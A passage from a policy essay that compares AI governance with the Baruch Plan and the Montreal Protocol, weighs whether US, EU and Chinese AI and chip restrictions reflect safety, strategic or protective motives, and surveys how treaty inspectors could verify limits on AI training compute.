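In the case of the Baruch Plan of 1946, the suspected advantage was military. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspection alone could not stop governments from secretly turning civilian nuclear plants to military use. It recommended that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants everywhere. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations, adding punishments for violators that no country could veto.

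Under Bernard Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones after an adequate control system was working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and would negotiate controls separately.

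Baruch's plan put inspection before disarmament and Gromyko's put disarmament first, so each required one side to trust the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. If the United States then declared the controls inadequate, it would keep its monopoly and would have learned where Soviet industry was. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs without any way to know whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

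Moscow also objected on economic grounds. Gromyko said in 1947 that the Soviet Union couldn't count on the goodwill of the majority that would run the authority. That majority would have controlled mines and power plants, so countries friendly to Washington could have decided how much atomic energy Soviet industry received.

American conduct during the talks made the Soviet reading easier to believe. The United States kept producing bombs and exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, the first of them seventeen days after Baruch's speech. However, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the original scheme, seems to have been a sincere attempt to end national control of atomic weapons. It proposed spreading the plants among countries so that nobody would gain if the system collapsed. The Soviet position is no easier to interpret, because Stalin was already building a bomb, which his scientists tested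 in 1949, and he might have refused any terms that stopped him.

At the end of December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet consent. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed international inspection of declared plants, but Western governments thought the proposal was too weak. Neither side offered a first step that would have meant giving something up but left it safe if the other side went no further, such as destroying some bombs in return for access to some mines. Such a trade would have been difficult because so few bombs existed that each one mattered.

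### Which remedies could work for AI

Few of these remedies provided evidence of what anyone wanted. Most of them reduced the harm that a bad motive could do.

| Remedy | Where governments tried it | What it did about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in the proposer's own commercial plants | NPT | Gave some evidence against a commercial motive, mainly at advanced plants |
| Limits on both production and consumption, weighted by harm | Montreal Protocol | Left less room to shift the cost to other countries |
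| Regular reviews by expert panels | Montreal Protocol | Took the judgement of the danger out of the proposer's hands |
| Extra time and money for poorer countries | Montreal Protocol | Reduced their losses, whoever profited |
| Rules protecting commercial secrets | NPT, and the draft biological weapons protocol | Limited what a dishonest government could learn through inspection |
| A promise to disarm once controls worked | Baruch Plan | Nothing, because it relied on trusting the side with the bombs |

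The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for AI but also the least similar. CFCs had substitutes that worked nearly as well, and European companies could make them too. A country that gives up a more capable AI model may have nothing comparable to replace it with, and a Chinese developer would gain little from a limit that required American safety tests. Giving up CFCs also left no country weaker in war. Grace periods would be riskier for AI, because one dangerous system could do great harm wherever it was built, whereas a small country that kept using CFCs for ten years added only a little to a global total. Extra time would make sense for countries far from the frontier, but not for the second-strongest developer. Expert panels would also have much less to start from, because there is no agreed way to weight models by harm as there was for CFCs.

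Governments could copy the American nuclear offer more directly. A government that wanted foreign AI companies to accept inspection could open its own leading developers first, and let the suspicious side choose which ones. But nuclear inspectors could work by tracking a material, while AI inspectors, like those in biology, may have to examine a company's most valuable secrets, in this case its model weights and training methods. Someone could copy these in far less time than it takes to build a centrifuge. The exemption for national security would also be harder to define, because the same data centre can train a commercial model one week and a military one the next.

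The dispute over the Baruch Plan is closest to the argument between Washington and Beijing. Amodei's plan would ask China to limit its pace while American export controls stayed in place. To Beijing, that looks much like asking the Soviet Union to open its mines while the United States kept the bomb. The comparison isn't exact, because only the United States had bombs to give up in 1946. The United States and China both have working AI systems they could restrict, so they could exchange small limits in stages.

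## Do existing AI restrictions look like safety measures or economic protection?

If Washington and Beijing ever exchanged limits on AI in stages, they would start from the restrictions they already have. These are better evidence of motive than speeches, because officials have had to draft them, grant exemptions and decide what to do when companies complained. Four questions, drawn from the trade and treaty disputes, help to sort them:

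1. Does the measure bind its author's own firms?
2. Does it treat equal dangers equally?
3. Is there a less restrictive way to the same end?
4. Does the author trade it away for money or concessions?

Each motive predicts different answers:

| Question | Safety motive | Strategic motive | Protective motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds own firms? | Yes, where they create the same danger | Binds firms that supply the rival, spares those that build national power | Spares them, or burdens them lightly |
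| Equal dangers treated equally? | Yes | No, the user's nationality matters | No, the supplier's nationality matters |
| Less restrictive way? | The author takes it | Only if it preserves the lead | The author ignores it |
| Traded away? | Only if the danger falls | Only for a gain in power | Readily, for sales or market access |

No single answer is decisive. If one fact is relevant to two questions, an observer should count it only once, as the Appellate Body did in the Australia–Salmon case.

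### What Washington said its chip controls were for

The American controls began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them on the grounds that China could use advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. Accidents and loss of control were not the concern. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, again on military grounds, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

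The chip controls did burden Americans. Nvidia lost sales, and US citizens could no longer support chip production at certain Chinese plants. But the 2023 package also blacklisted 13 Chinese entities developing advanced chips, so foreign factories needed an American licence to make chips for them. That restriction helps protect Nvidia from Chinese competitors. The effect on American industry therefore varies by control and by industry.

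Of the US restrictions, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Nvidia attacked and the next administration dropped, came closest to having a safety rationale. It included controls on exports of some model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as intended to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give access to anyone willing to accept certain safety and security measures. A buyer could therefore improve its position by behaving more safely, as a sincere safety restriction should allow. But the rule also sorted countries into tiers, with China in the bottom one.

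### The H200 and the 25 per cent

The US began tying chip export licences to payment in August 2025, when Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. On 8 December President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the sales would "strengthen national security".

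The regulation itself took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then officials had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that they started out expecting to refuse. They would now decide case by case. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Commerce gave as its reason the need to maintain American "technological superiority". An exporter has to meet several conditions, and they serve different purposes:

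- Sales to China may not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.
- An independent laboratory, headquartered in the United States, must test a sample there before export.

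The supply condition favours American AI developers, who get priority access to the chips. The 50 per cent cap is strategic, and Commerce wrote that it wanted to stop China's computing capacity from overtaking America's. Screening customers could reduce misuse. The laboratory only confirms that a chip is as slow as the seller claims, though it sounds like a safety measure. None of the conditions covers whether the buyer tests its AI models for dangerous abilities.

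The cap is also high for a government that considers the chips dangerous. If Nvidia had sold a hypothetical one million H200s in the United States, it could apply to sell 500,000 to China. In November the same department would require a licence when a Chinese company rented as few as about 758 of them abroad.

The way the government collects its fee reveals even more about its motives. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that on 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that were not intended for use in the United States. The easier export review applies only to chips exported from the United States, while shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Foreign factories make most of these chips, so the chips must enter the United States first to qualify, and Covington's *US Commerce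 Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes that the tariff would presumably apply when they do. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Testing is a separate reason to bring the chips into the country, though an American laboratory could presumably send staff to Taiwan to test them there.

The same regulation makes it harder for Chinese companies to get H200s for their data centres abroad than for those in China. A Chinese company that wanted the chips for a data centre in Shanghai could get a case-by-case review, but if it wanted them for its own data centre in Malaysia, officials would start from a presumption of refusal. If safety or military advantage were the main concern, Malaysia should be the better location, because Washington has more influence there.

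The fee doesn't fit a safety motive very well. A higher price means fewer sales, but the fee rises with the price of a chip rather than the danger it poses, and a chip that a Chinese developer has paid 25 per cent extra for can train the same models. The fee doesn't fit a protective motive very well either, because it takes money from an American company or its customers. It suggests that the government wanted revenue, which none of the three motives covers.

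One strategic argument for selling American chips to China is that Chinese developers who depend on them have less reason to support a domestic supplier. Beijing seems to have taken this argument seriously. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed H200s because of Chinese import restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

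### Selling Blackwell when it is old

A B200, from Nvidia's current Blackwell generation of chips, has more than twice the performance of an H200 by the measure Commerce uses. In an interview in Shenzhen, Trump said that Nvidia might sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, "because they'll have something else". He described the H200s he had already allowed as "semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. On 30 November, *Трамп* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported him saying that two forthcoming chips would make Blackwell outdated and that China should not get Blackwell. The statements are consistent if he meant that China should not get Blackwell yet.

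Trump treats how far China is behind as what matters, which is the clearest evidence of a strategic motive in the history of the controls. The danger from a misused or uncontrollable model depends instead on what the model can do. A Blackwell chip will be able to train at least as dangerous a model in 2029 as it can today, and probably a more dangerous one, because algorithms keep improving.

A safety advocate could still defend a delay. If American developers encounter each new dangerous ability two years before anyone else, they have two years to build defences before it spreads. I find that argument respectable, but a government acting on it would tie the date of sale to whether the defences worked, and Trump tied it to Nvidia's next product.

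Congress wants to give the executive branch less discretion over chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren support, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. By November it had reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The latest rule is about rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in Southeast Asia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes Commerce as saying that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Commerce objects to who trains the models, so even excellent safety practices do not count in a Chinese developer's favor.

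Some details of the restrictions do correspond to the level of danger. Computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or videos to users, is exempt if the parties file a report. Such systems are unlikely to design a weapon, so a government worried about either safety or military power could exempt them. The exemption also helps Chinese internet companies.

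The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States lifts the new licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, but not the separate control on data centres that serve Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this control has no licence exceptions. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence unless the supplier knows that the company will rent Chinese customers more than the threshold amount. American cloud companies thus lose some Chinese business under the rule.

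American companies still gain an advantage over local competitors. A Malaysian company that wanted the same chips to serve Malaysian hospitals would have to wait for a licence. Commerce can correctly say that American companies are easier to punish if chips go missing, but it could have let Malaysian companies qualify if they accepted the same monthly reports and an audit. The rule already has an exception for certain preapproved entities for the United Arab Emirates, so Commerce could have written one for Malaysia too.

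The control also leaves a gap inside the United States. It covers only exports and foreign data centres, so a Chinese company may rent any amount of computing power from a data centre in Virginia. This sends business to American data centre operators, which could be an economic motive for the gap. It also puts the work where American police and courts can reach it, so a security motive is plausible too. A third explanation is that officials may have left out domestic data centres because they doubted that they could regulate them. Commerce had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

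The gap may matter in practice. Vedomosti reports that a CBS News investigation found Nvidia was selling its most advanced chips to at least two US-based companies controlled by Chinese firms. The chief executive of one of the parent firms had graduated from a Chinese military university.

The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A government that mainly feared misuse would have kept or replaced that control, because stolen weights, unlike chips, can be copied at once. The administration had never enforced the control, so removing it had little immediate effect, but the decision shows that preventing misuse was not its main priority.

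The evidence on concessions is mixed. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary of other outlets' stories by the aggregator Head Topics, relays reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before travelling to Shenzhen. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Yet the rule came out before the two leaders met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually disclaim their own regulations, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of a split within the government. Apparently only some officials wanted to keep the issue for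 bargaining.

The chip controls are mainly strategic. The official texts describe them that way, and most exemptions fit that purpose. The controls also provide economic protection, but unevenly. American developers and cloud companies gain, while Nvidia loses sales. The fee is harder to explain as a response to any danger. The controls can be read as a safety measure only on Scher and Thiergart's argument that the American lead makes safety possible. On that argument, Washington should be using the lead to slow down and test, but the chip rules do not require American developers to do either.

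### The June 2026 suspension of Mythos and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export-control directives to cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that such directives amount to an unofficial licensing system, in which officials decide which models are available to the public, which are limited to approved users, and which are available to no one. He writes that the directives stemmed at least partly from a suspicion that entities in China could access advanced American models and use them to attack US critical infrastructure.

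He doesn't name the official who gave the order or describe the evidence behind it. So the stated reason is a suspicion about China, and it's unclear how well founded that suspicion was.

Protectionism is a poor explanation for the restriction. A government trying to sell more American AI would not have cut off one of the country's most successful exporters and shown foreign customers that they can lose access to American models overnight. MacCarthy calls this power a "kill switch" and expects it to make other countries less willing to give up Chinese models.

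It is harder to tell whether the motive was safety or strategy. Anthropic itself had recognised the danger of hacking in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. But a limit on foreigners doesn't stop an American criminal from using the same model, and it treats a Danish hospital like a Chinese intelligence agency. Officials could have kept access open for approved foreign users, as Anthropic had done for selected partners. That would have taken longer to arrange, which is a fair excuse in an emergency but becomes less convincing each week.

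The reason the suspension ended would be better evidence of whether it tracked the danger than the reason it began. It did if officials restored access because Anthropic had fixed a weakness or blocked the suspected users, but not if they did so because customers complained or a foreign government offered something in return. MacCarthy, writing in mid-July, doesn't explain why access was restored, so the fourth question can't be answered here. A WTO panel applying the security exception would have the same trouble, though it would require only a plausible link to a real emergency.

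### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models put on the European market, whoever makes them. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

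American officials say that rules like these single out American companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules that he said discriminated against American technology. The European Commission replied that the rules apply to every company in the EU market, regardless of origin, and that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own territory.

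The Americans are right that the EU's heavier duties fall mostly on American companies, since most of the largest models come from the United States. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, which European ones needn't do. The copyright duties serve publishers and artists, many of them European, and are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

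But the EU AI Act is much better designed than the hushkit rule. Its threshold depends on the computation used to train a model, not the developer's nationality, so French and American developers whose models used the same amount have the same duties. By outside estimates, at least one model from Mistral, the leading French developer, is above the threshold. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 got two more years to comply. This mostly helps American companies, because they had released most of those models, whereas the comparable exemption in the hushkit rule protected aircraft on European registers.

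European opposition to the Act also suggests that it isn't protectionist. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly out of concern for Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act. Domestic firms don't usually ask to delay a rule they expect to profit from. This isn't proof, since Airbus also opposed the hushkit rule, but the objectors to the Act included the developers that a protectionist rule would benefit.

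The EU's law could be less restrictive, for example by leaving out the copyright duties. But to learn whether a model is dangerous, the EU probably needs at least something close to testing and incident reports, and neither requirement keeps foreign models out.

A protectionist motive could still appear in enforcement. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and a few months are too short to show whether it treats Mistral as strictly as Meta. A trade statement in August 2025 committed the EU and the United States to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without naming the AI Act. If the Commission enforced the Act less strictly against American models in return for lower tariffs, that would suggest it had never thought the Act's requirements very important for safety. It could also mean that the Commission thought them important but gave way under pressure,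 as European governments did over hushkits.

### China's controls on models

Evidence about China is thinner. It is well established that China reviews AI services before release, mainly to control the content they generate, and that it has approved no American model for public use. Two newer steps are less certain because MacCarthy reports them in an opinion piece. He writes that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allowed American surveillance, and that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access for approved users only. China may never adopt that requirement.

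#### Foreign models

China's refusal to approve American models shelters Chinese developers from competition at home. Chinese services also go through review, but they can pass, and so far no American firm has. This looks like economic protection, but it also looks like ordinary political censorship, which would exclude American models even if China had no AI industry.

The American companies don't officially offer their models in China, but Chinese researchers use them through foreign proxies, and the authorities have tolerated this. If Beijing had mainly wanted to protect its developers, it would have had good reason to stop the practice years ago. It probably tolerated the practice because Chinese researchers found the models useful.

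The reported instruction about Anthropic also blocks few lawful sales, since the company already refuses Chinese-owned customers. The stated reason for the instruction is surveillance, a concern about the model's nationality much like Washington's concern about Chinese models. A less restrictive measure would bar such models only from government offices and sensitive companies. Outsiders could test whether the claimed flaws exist, and publishing a description of them would make the security explanation much stronger.

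#### The most capable Chinese models

If China closes its best models, it will hurt its own companies, which compete by giving their models away. That would be the strongest evidence in this group against a motive of economic protection. MacCarthy attributes the plan to a fear that the United States could use Chinese models to attack Chinese networks, which would make the motive security against a rival. Closing the models would also have some benefit for everyone's safety, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. But there could be a commercial motive too, since closed models are easier to charge for.

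So far, the plan has only been reported. After Amodei's September essay, Global Times was still citing an analysis that praised leading Chinese models for being free to download, which suggests that no general ban was in effect by then.

#### Imported chips

The evidence for Beijing's restrictions on the H200 is firmer, because Nvidia itself said that it had stopped shipping. The restrictions deprive Chinese AI developers of good chips and give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Protection of the domestic chip industry explains them well, as does a strategic wish not to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, but no published danger does.

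MacCarthy proposes a less restrictive approach for both countries, in which a neutral body would set standards on the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and independent auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones, against them. He warns that the United States may prefer to ban Chinese models outright to protect its own companies. Such a ban would also hurt American businesses. By one count he cites, Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

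### Results

| Measure | Binds own firms? | Equal dangers treated equally? | Less restrictive way? | Traded away? | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022 to January 2025 | Chip sellers yes, AI developers no | No, by nationality | Partly taken in the Diffusion Rule | Not at first; a share of revenue from August 2025 | Strategic |
| H200 change, January 2026 | Chip sellers, through the fee and the cap | No | Yes, conditions on how buyers use the chips | Yes, for 25 per cent | Strategic and fiscal |
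| Rule of November 2026 | Partly; US companies exempt from one licence | No, by nationality and location | Yes, audits for local companies | Reports of delay for diplomacy | Strategic, with protective effects |
| Suspension of Mythos and Fable 5 | Yes | No, foreigners only | Yes, approved foreign users | Unknown | Strategic or safety |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Mostly | Somewhat, without the copyright duties | Too early to tell | Safety, with some other aims |
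| China's exclusion of US models | Reviews domestic models too | No | Yes, limits on sensitive users | No clear sign | Political control, protective, strategic |
| China's reported closing of top models | Yes, if adopted | Unknown | Yes, closing only models that fail tests | Unknown | Strategic or safety, if confirmed |
| China's limits on H200 imports | AI developers yes, chipmakers no | No stated danger to compare | Unclear | Possibly a bargaining tool | Protective or strategic |

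The four questions distinguish protection from the other motives fairly well, but they often fail to distinguish safety from strategy. A government that fears Chinese misuse of AI and one that wants to stay ahead of China would both restrict chips by nationality. But if a Chinese developer agreed to foreign inspection and passed the same safety tests as an American one, a US government motivated by safety would sell it Blackwell chips, at least for civilian use, while one motivated by strategy would refuse. Nobody has made such an offer.

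## What can inspection and monitoring prove?

If a Chinese developer accepted foreign inspection, and American developers did too, inspectors could learn a good deal about how each country used the AI chips it had declared. They would be much less sure whether either country had undeclared chips, and they would learn little about why a government wanted a limit.

A simple hypothetical treaty shows how the checks would fit together. Suppose two countries agree that nobody will carry out a training run that uses more than a million chip-days of computation, which is the work of 10,000 leading chips for 100 days.

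### From declaration to check

Baker and colleagues would have every organisation with thousands of AI chips declare which chips it owns and what work it does on them. The account of the work would include model weights, data and code, ideally in a form that lets foreign inspectors run tests on the material without reading it. Inspectors would then check four claims:

1. Each declared training run happened as described.
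2. Each run was below the threshold.
3. The declared chips did no other work large enough to break the limit.
4. No large collection of chips is missing from the declaration.

A country that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, a violator will build a hidden one, and the treaty's real detection rate will be close to 30 per cent.

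For the declared chips, the operator has to show that too little computing time is unaccounted for to allow a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 1.8 million chip-days available over 90 days. If it were the country's only data centre, the operator would have to explain a little over 800,000 chip-days, or 44 per cent, to leave less than a million unexplained. But developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a country with ten such data centres would have to keep the unexplained total across all ten below a million chip-days. That means explaining more than 94 per cent of its computing time.

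Honest developers may find it hard to match the computation they declare to the work their chips performed. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest developer could claim the same repetition and use the extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations for something else.

### Checking declared chips

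Inspectors can start by counting chips. Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, they would visit each data centre, check the identifiers of a random sample of chips, install cameras and watch the exits, as the START nuclear arms treaty allowed at some weapons sites. This would show whether chips go missing, but not what the remaining ones compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The most demanding kind of audit, which includes destroying sample chips to examine them, isn't feasible yet.

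Inspectors can check what the chips computed by repeating part of the work. The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick a random stretch of training between two copies, rerun it on computers both sides trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. This would expose an invented training run, unless the developer had designed its data or code to pass the check without doing the work. Baker and colleagues list that trick among the problems researchers still have to solve.

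Inspectors could also attach their own devices to a data centre, and Baker and colleagues count two kinds as separate layers of verification. One kind, the network tap, records the data that chips exchange, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips to record all of this data, and inspectors could not read encrypted traffic without the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produces traffic with the same hashes.

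Sensors for power use, heat and similar measurements reveal much less about the data, but they can indicate that chips were used more heavily than the declaration implies. They are imprecise, so a small violation could fit within their margin of error. A government might also disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model by running the training perhaps 20 per cent slower, a delay it could easily accept. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code briefly while they record the normal power pattern of permitted work, and investigating later departures from that pattern.

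Another method makes large training runs impractical, so that inspectors don't have to recognise them. Chips would work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups and to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the much larger updates that chips share during training. Inspectors could check the connections with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The limits might also block permitted uses such as generating video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around them.

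The chips themselves could also provide evidence. In Baker and colleagues' on-chip layer, each chip runs only approved system software and produces a signed record of its work. This would give inspectors the fullest view of any method, as long as nobody could tamper with the chip.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, put a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone breaks in. The processor could log the chip's work, block connections to other chips, or stop the chip unless a regulator renewed its licence. A country that suspects a strategic motive has good reason to fear these licences, because whoever controls them could shut down its AI industry. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the inspected country issues its own licences and the inspectors can see every licence but can't refuse any.

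Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible each mechanism was and how long it would take to prepare:

| Mechanism | Access that inspectors need | Feasibility and preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Register and count of chips | Entry to data centres | High, under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of exits | Permanent equipment at the perimeter | High, under 2 years |
| Chips that reveal their location through timed signals | An internet connection to each chip | High, 2–4 years |
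| Slow connections between groups of chips | Visits and cameras, but no code | High, under 1 year |
| Recognising permitted work by its power and network patterns | Sensors and a temporary view of the code | High, under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Code, data and weights, in a jointly trusted data centre | Medium, 1–5 years |
| FlexHEGs | A device fitted to each chip | Medium, 2–5 years |
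| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Contact with staff | High, under 1 year |
| Satellite images | None | High, under 1 year |

The time estimates hold only if someone does the work. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no attention. They knew of $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of one large data centre. Governments that needed to check compliance with a treaty soon would have to rely mostly on inspectors with a lot of access.

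Letting foreign inspectors count chips gives away fairly little, while letting them re-run training work exposes a country's most valuable software. A government that was secretly breaking the restrictions would be especially reluctant to allow re-runs, so agreeing to them is better evidence that a government means to obey than agreeing to a chip count. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an honest government would also want to protect its developers' models.

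### Looking for undeclared chips

Inspectors can install equipment at a declared data centre and ask the operator to explain a strange reading, but they can do neither at a site they don't know about. If they search a country and find nothing, it may have no hidden data centre, or it may have hidden one well.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a secret site. If their search had a 30 per cent chance of finding such a site, finding nothing would lower their estimate only to 15 per cent. If it had a 95 per cent chance, finding nothing would lower their estimate to about 1 per cent.

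Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models come to need less computation. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. In the example treaty, a secret site with 5,000 chips would reach the computation limit in 200 days, compared with 100 days for 10,000 chips. A patient government could therefore break the limit using a site too small for satellites to detect reliably.

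Researchers also don't know where most of today's chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and identified facilities that hold 15 per cent of them. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown ones. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies could find many more. But Epoch's search was also easier in one respect, because most of the owners weren't trying to hide.

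Hiding a data center underwater is less practical than it sounds. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training run on the seabed using the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Inspectors would struggle to detect the heat or noise of a working underwater site. They would have a better chance of detecting it during construction, because few shipyards can build the hulls and the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues think a government would more likely build underground or inside what looks like an ordinary factory.

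Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips instead of searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, three firms supply the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips made before the treaty. That would still be a large problem, since millions of chips already exist.

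#### People who know

Baker and colleagues' other three layers are interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. They can help with all four checks, especially detecting hidden sites, because a government can hide a building more easily than it can keep everyone who works there silent. Many people can be involved in developing a frontier model. The published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

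Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 95 per cent with 300 people, but 26 per cent with 30. The real chances are probably lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. AI also reduces the number of people a project needs, so inspectors can rely less on insiders to expose it just as AI becomes more dangerous.

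Whistleblowers need a safe way to reach inspectors, perhaps through regular private meetings that every employee has to attend. Interviews can draw information from people who never meant to reveal it, though trained staff may agree on a story. Both methods are ready for use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Intelligence agencies can combine informants, hacking and intercepted messages without the other country's permission. But a government may be unable to show other countries what its spies found without exposing the spies.

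Intelligence also comes closest to revealing motive. An intercepted discussion might show officials worrying about an accident, or celebrating what a limit would do to a competitor, although one conversation wouldn't show what the rest of the government wanted. Treaty interviews probably wouldn't help much if they were restricted to a narrow list of agreed questions, as Baker and colleagues suggest to protect secrets. Inspectors could ask an engineer whether a training run took place, but probably not why a minister had proposed the limit.

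### Compliance with mixed motives

A government protecting its companies' lead can pass every check as easily as one that fears an AI disaster. But inspection does work against a government that wants others to stop while it continues in secret. Suppose 100 governments propose a limit. Forty fear the danger, 30 plan to race ahead in secret, and 30 intend to obey because the limit protects their companies' lead. When other countries ask for inspection, 36 of the sincere governments agree, as do 27 of those protecting a lead, but only six of the secret racers do. The shares change as follows:

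| Aim | Before the request | Among the 69 that accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the danger | 40% | 52% |
| Race in secret | 30% | 9% |
| Protect a lead by obeying | 30% | 39% |

An observer can now worry much less about cheating, but has slightly more reason than before to suspect protectionism. Even if inspection were good enough that no secret racer accepted it, 43 per cent of the governments that did accept would still be protecting a lead. The treaty's terms, rather than better equipment, have to deal with that protectionism.

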